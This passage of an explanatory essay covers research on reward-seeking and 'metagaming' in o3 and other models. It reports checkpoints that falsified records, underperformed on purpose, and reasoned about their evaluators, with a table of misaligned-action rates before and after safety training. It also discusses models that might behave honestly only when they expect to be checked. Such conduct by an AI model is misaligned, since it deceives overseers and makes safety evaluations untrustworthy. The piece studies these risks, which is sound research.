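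Schoen and Nitishinskaya gave the model from the o3 run some of the tests from Anthropic's study but found no misbehaviour. Successful reward hacking had also stayed very rare during that part of training. A model can apparently become more reward-seeking even if it rarely fools its evaluators. This is plausible because thinking about what the evaluator rewards also helps a model earn rewards honestly. So an accurate evaluator can prevent a lot of cheating without preventing the motive to seek approval.

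### After safety training

The o3 model that OpenAI released had gone through safety training that the checkpoints had not. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released model on three tests: an impossible programming task, a scenario that put the model under pressure to falsify records, and one that gave it a reason to underperform on purpose.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
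|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't tell whether the apparent success in the second row means that the model now acts well for good reasons or that it has just stopped writing about its evaluator. Both figures rose in the third row. One of the researchers later said that the biggest question was how much of the tendency safety training had undone and how much it had masked, and that the training had "definitely" not undone it completely.

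Evidence about other released models is mixed. The original gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points in the evaluator's favour, but Kimi K2.5 had almost none. GPT-5.5, which also had safety training, clearly favoured the evaluator when the conflicting preferences appeared in the developer's instructions, but only weakly when they appeared in the user's message. Those results came from the less reliable method of stating preferences in the prompt.

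Open metagaming is rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT responses it sampled and 0.01 per cent of internal conversations with its coding agent. These figures are weak evidence about motives, because an ordinary request gives a model few reasons to mention an evaluator.

### Consequences for the four positions

The o3 results suggest that ordinary training can push a model toward seeking high scores without anyone intending it. If so, developers can't avoid Turner and Baker's problem just by deciding not to build a score-seeking agent. The results show how strongly beliefs about an evaluator affect a model's choices, mostly on short programming tasks. They don't show that a high score is the model's main aim, or how far it would go to deceive the evaluator.

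Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing its task. The honesty test nearly contradicts this prediction. When the late checkpoint believed that the evaluator rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91 per cent of the time, even though this meant leaving the task unfinished. Turner could reply that the documents had changed what the model took its task to be.

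Turner's approach also faces a more practical difficulty. A reward-seeking model earns the same rewards for good behaviour as a model with good values, so further rewards may do little to replace the reward-seeking motive once it has formed. Developers would have to notice the motive early. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the gap throughout training. A sudden rise might indicate that the evaluator has begun to reward something the model recognises as unwanted, though nobody has yet tested this use of the method.

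Shah can accept a model that wants approval, provided the evaluator is good enough. But he relies partly on the evaluator seeing the agent's reasoning, and the Anthropic results suggest that some thoughts about the evaluator never appear in writing. His approach also needs the model to believe that the evaluator is still checking its behavior. If the late checkpoint was honest only because it expected a reward for honesty, it would probably stop being honest where it expected no check. Good results in an alignment test would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

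None of these studies tested whether a KL penalty or another limit on search prevents reward-seeking. The gap grew over the o3 run, so stopping earlier might have left a smaller gap but a less capable model. MONA limits which schemes training can reward, but it wouldn't necessarily change the model's goals, and it could still teach the model to predict and pursue its overseer's approval.
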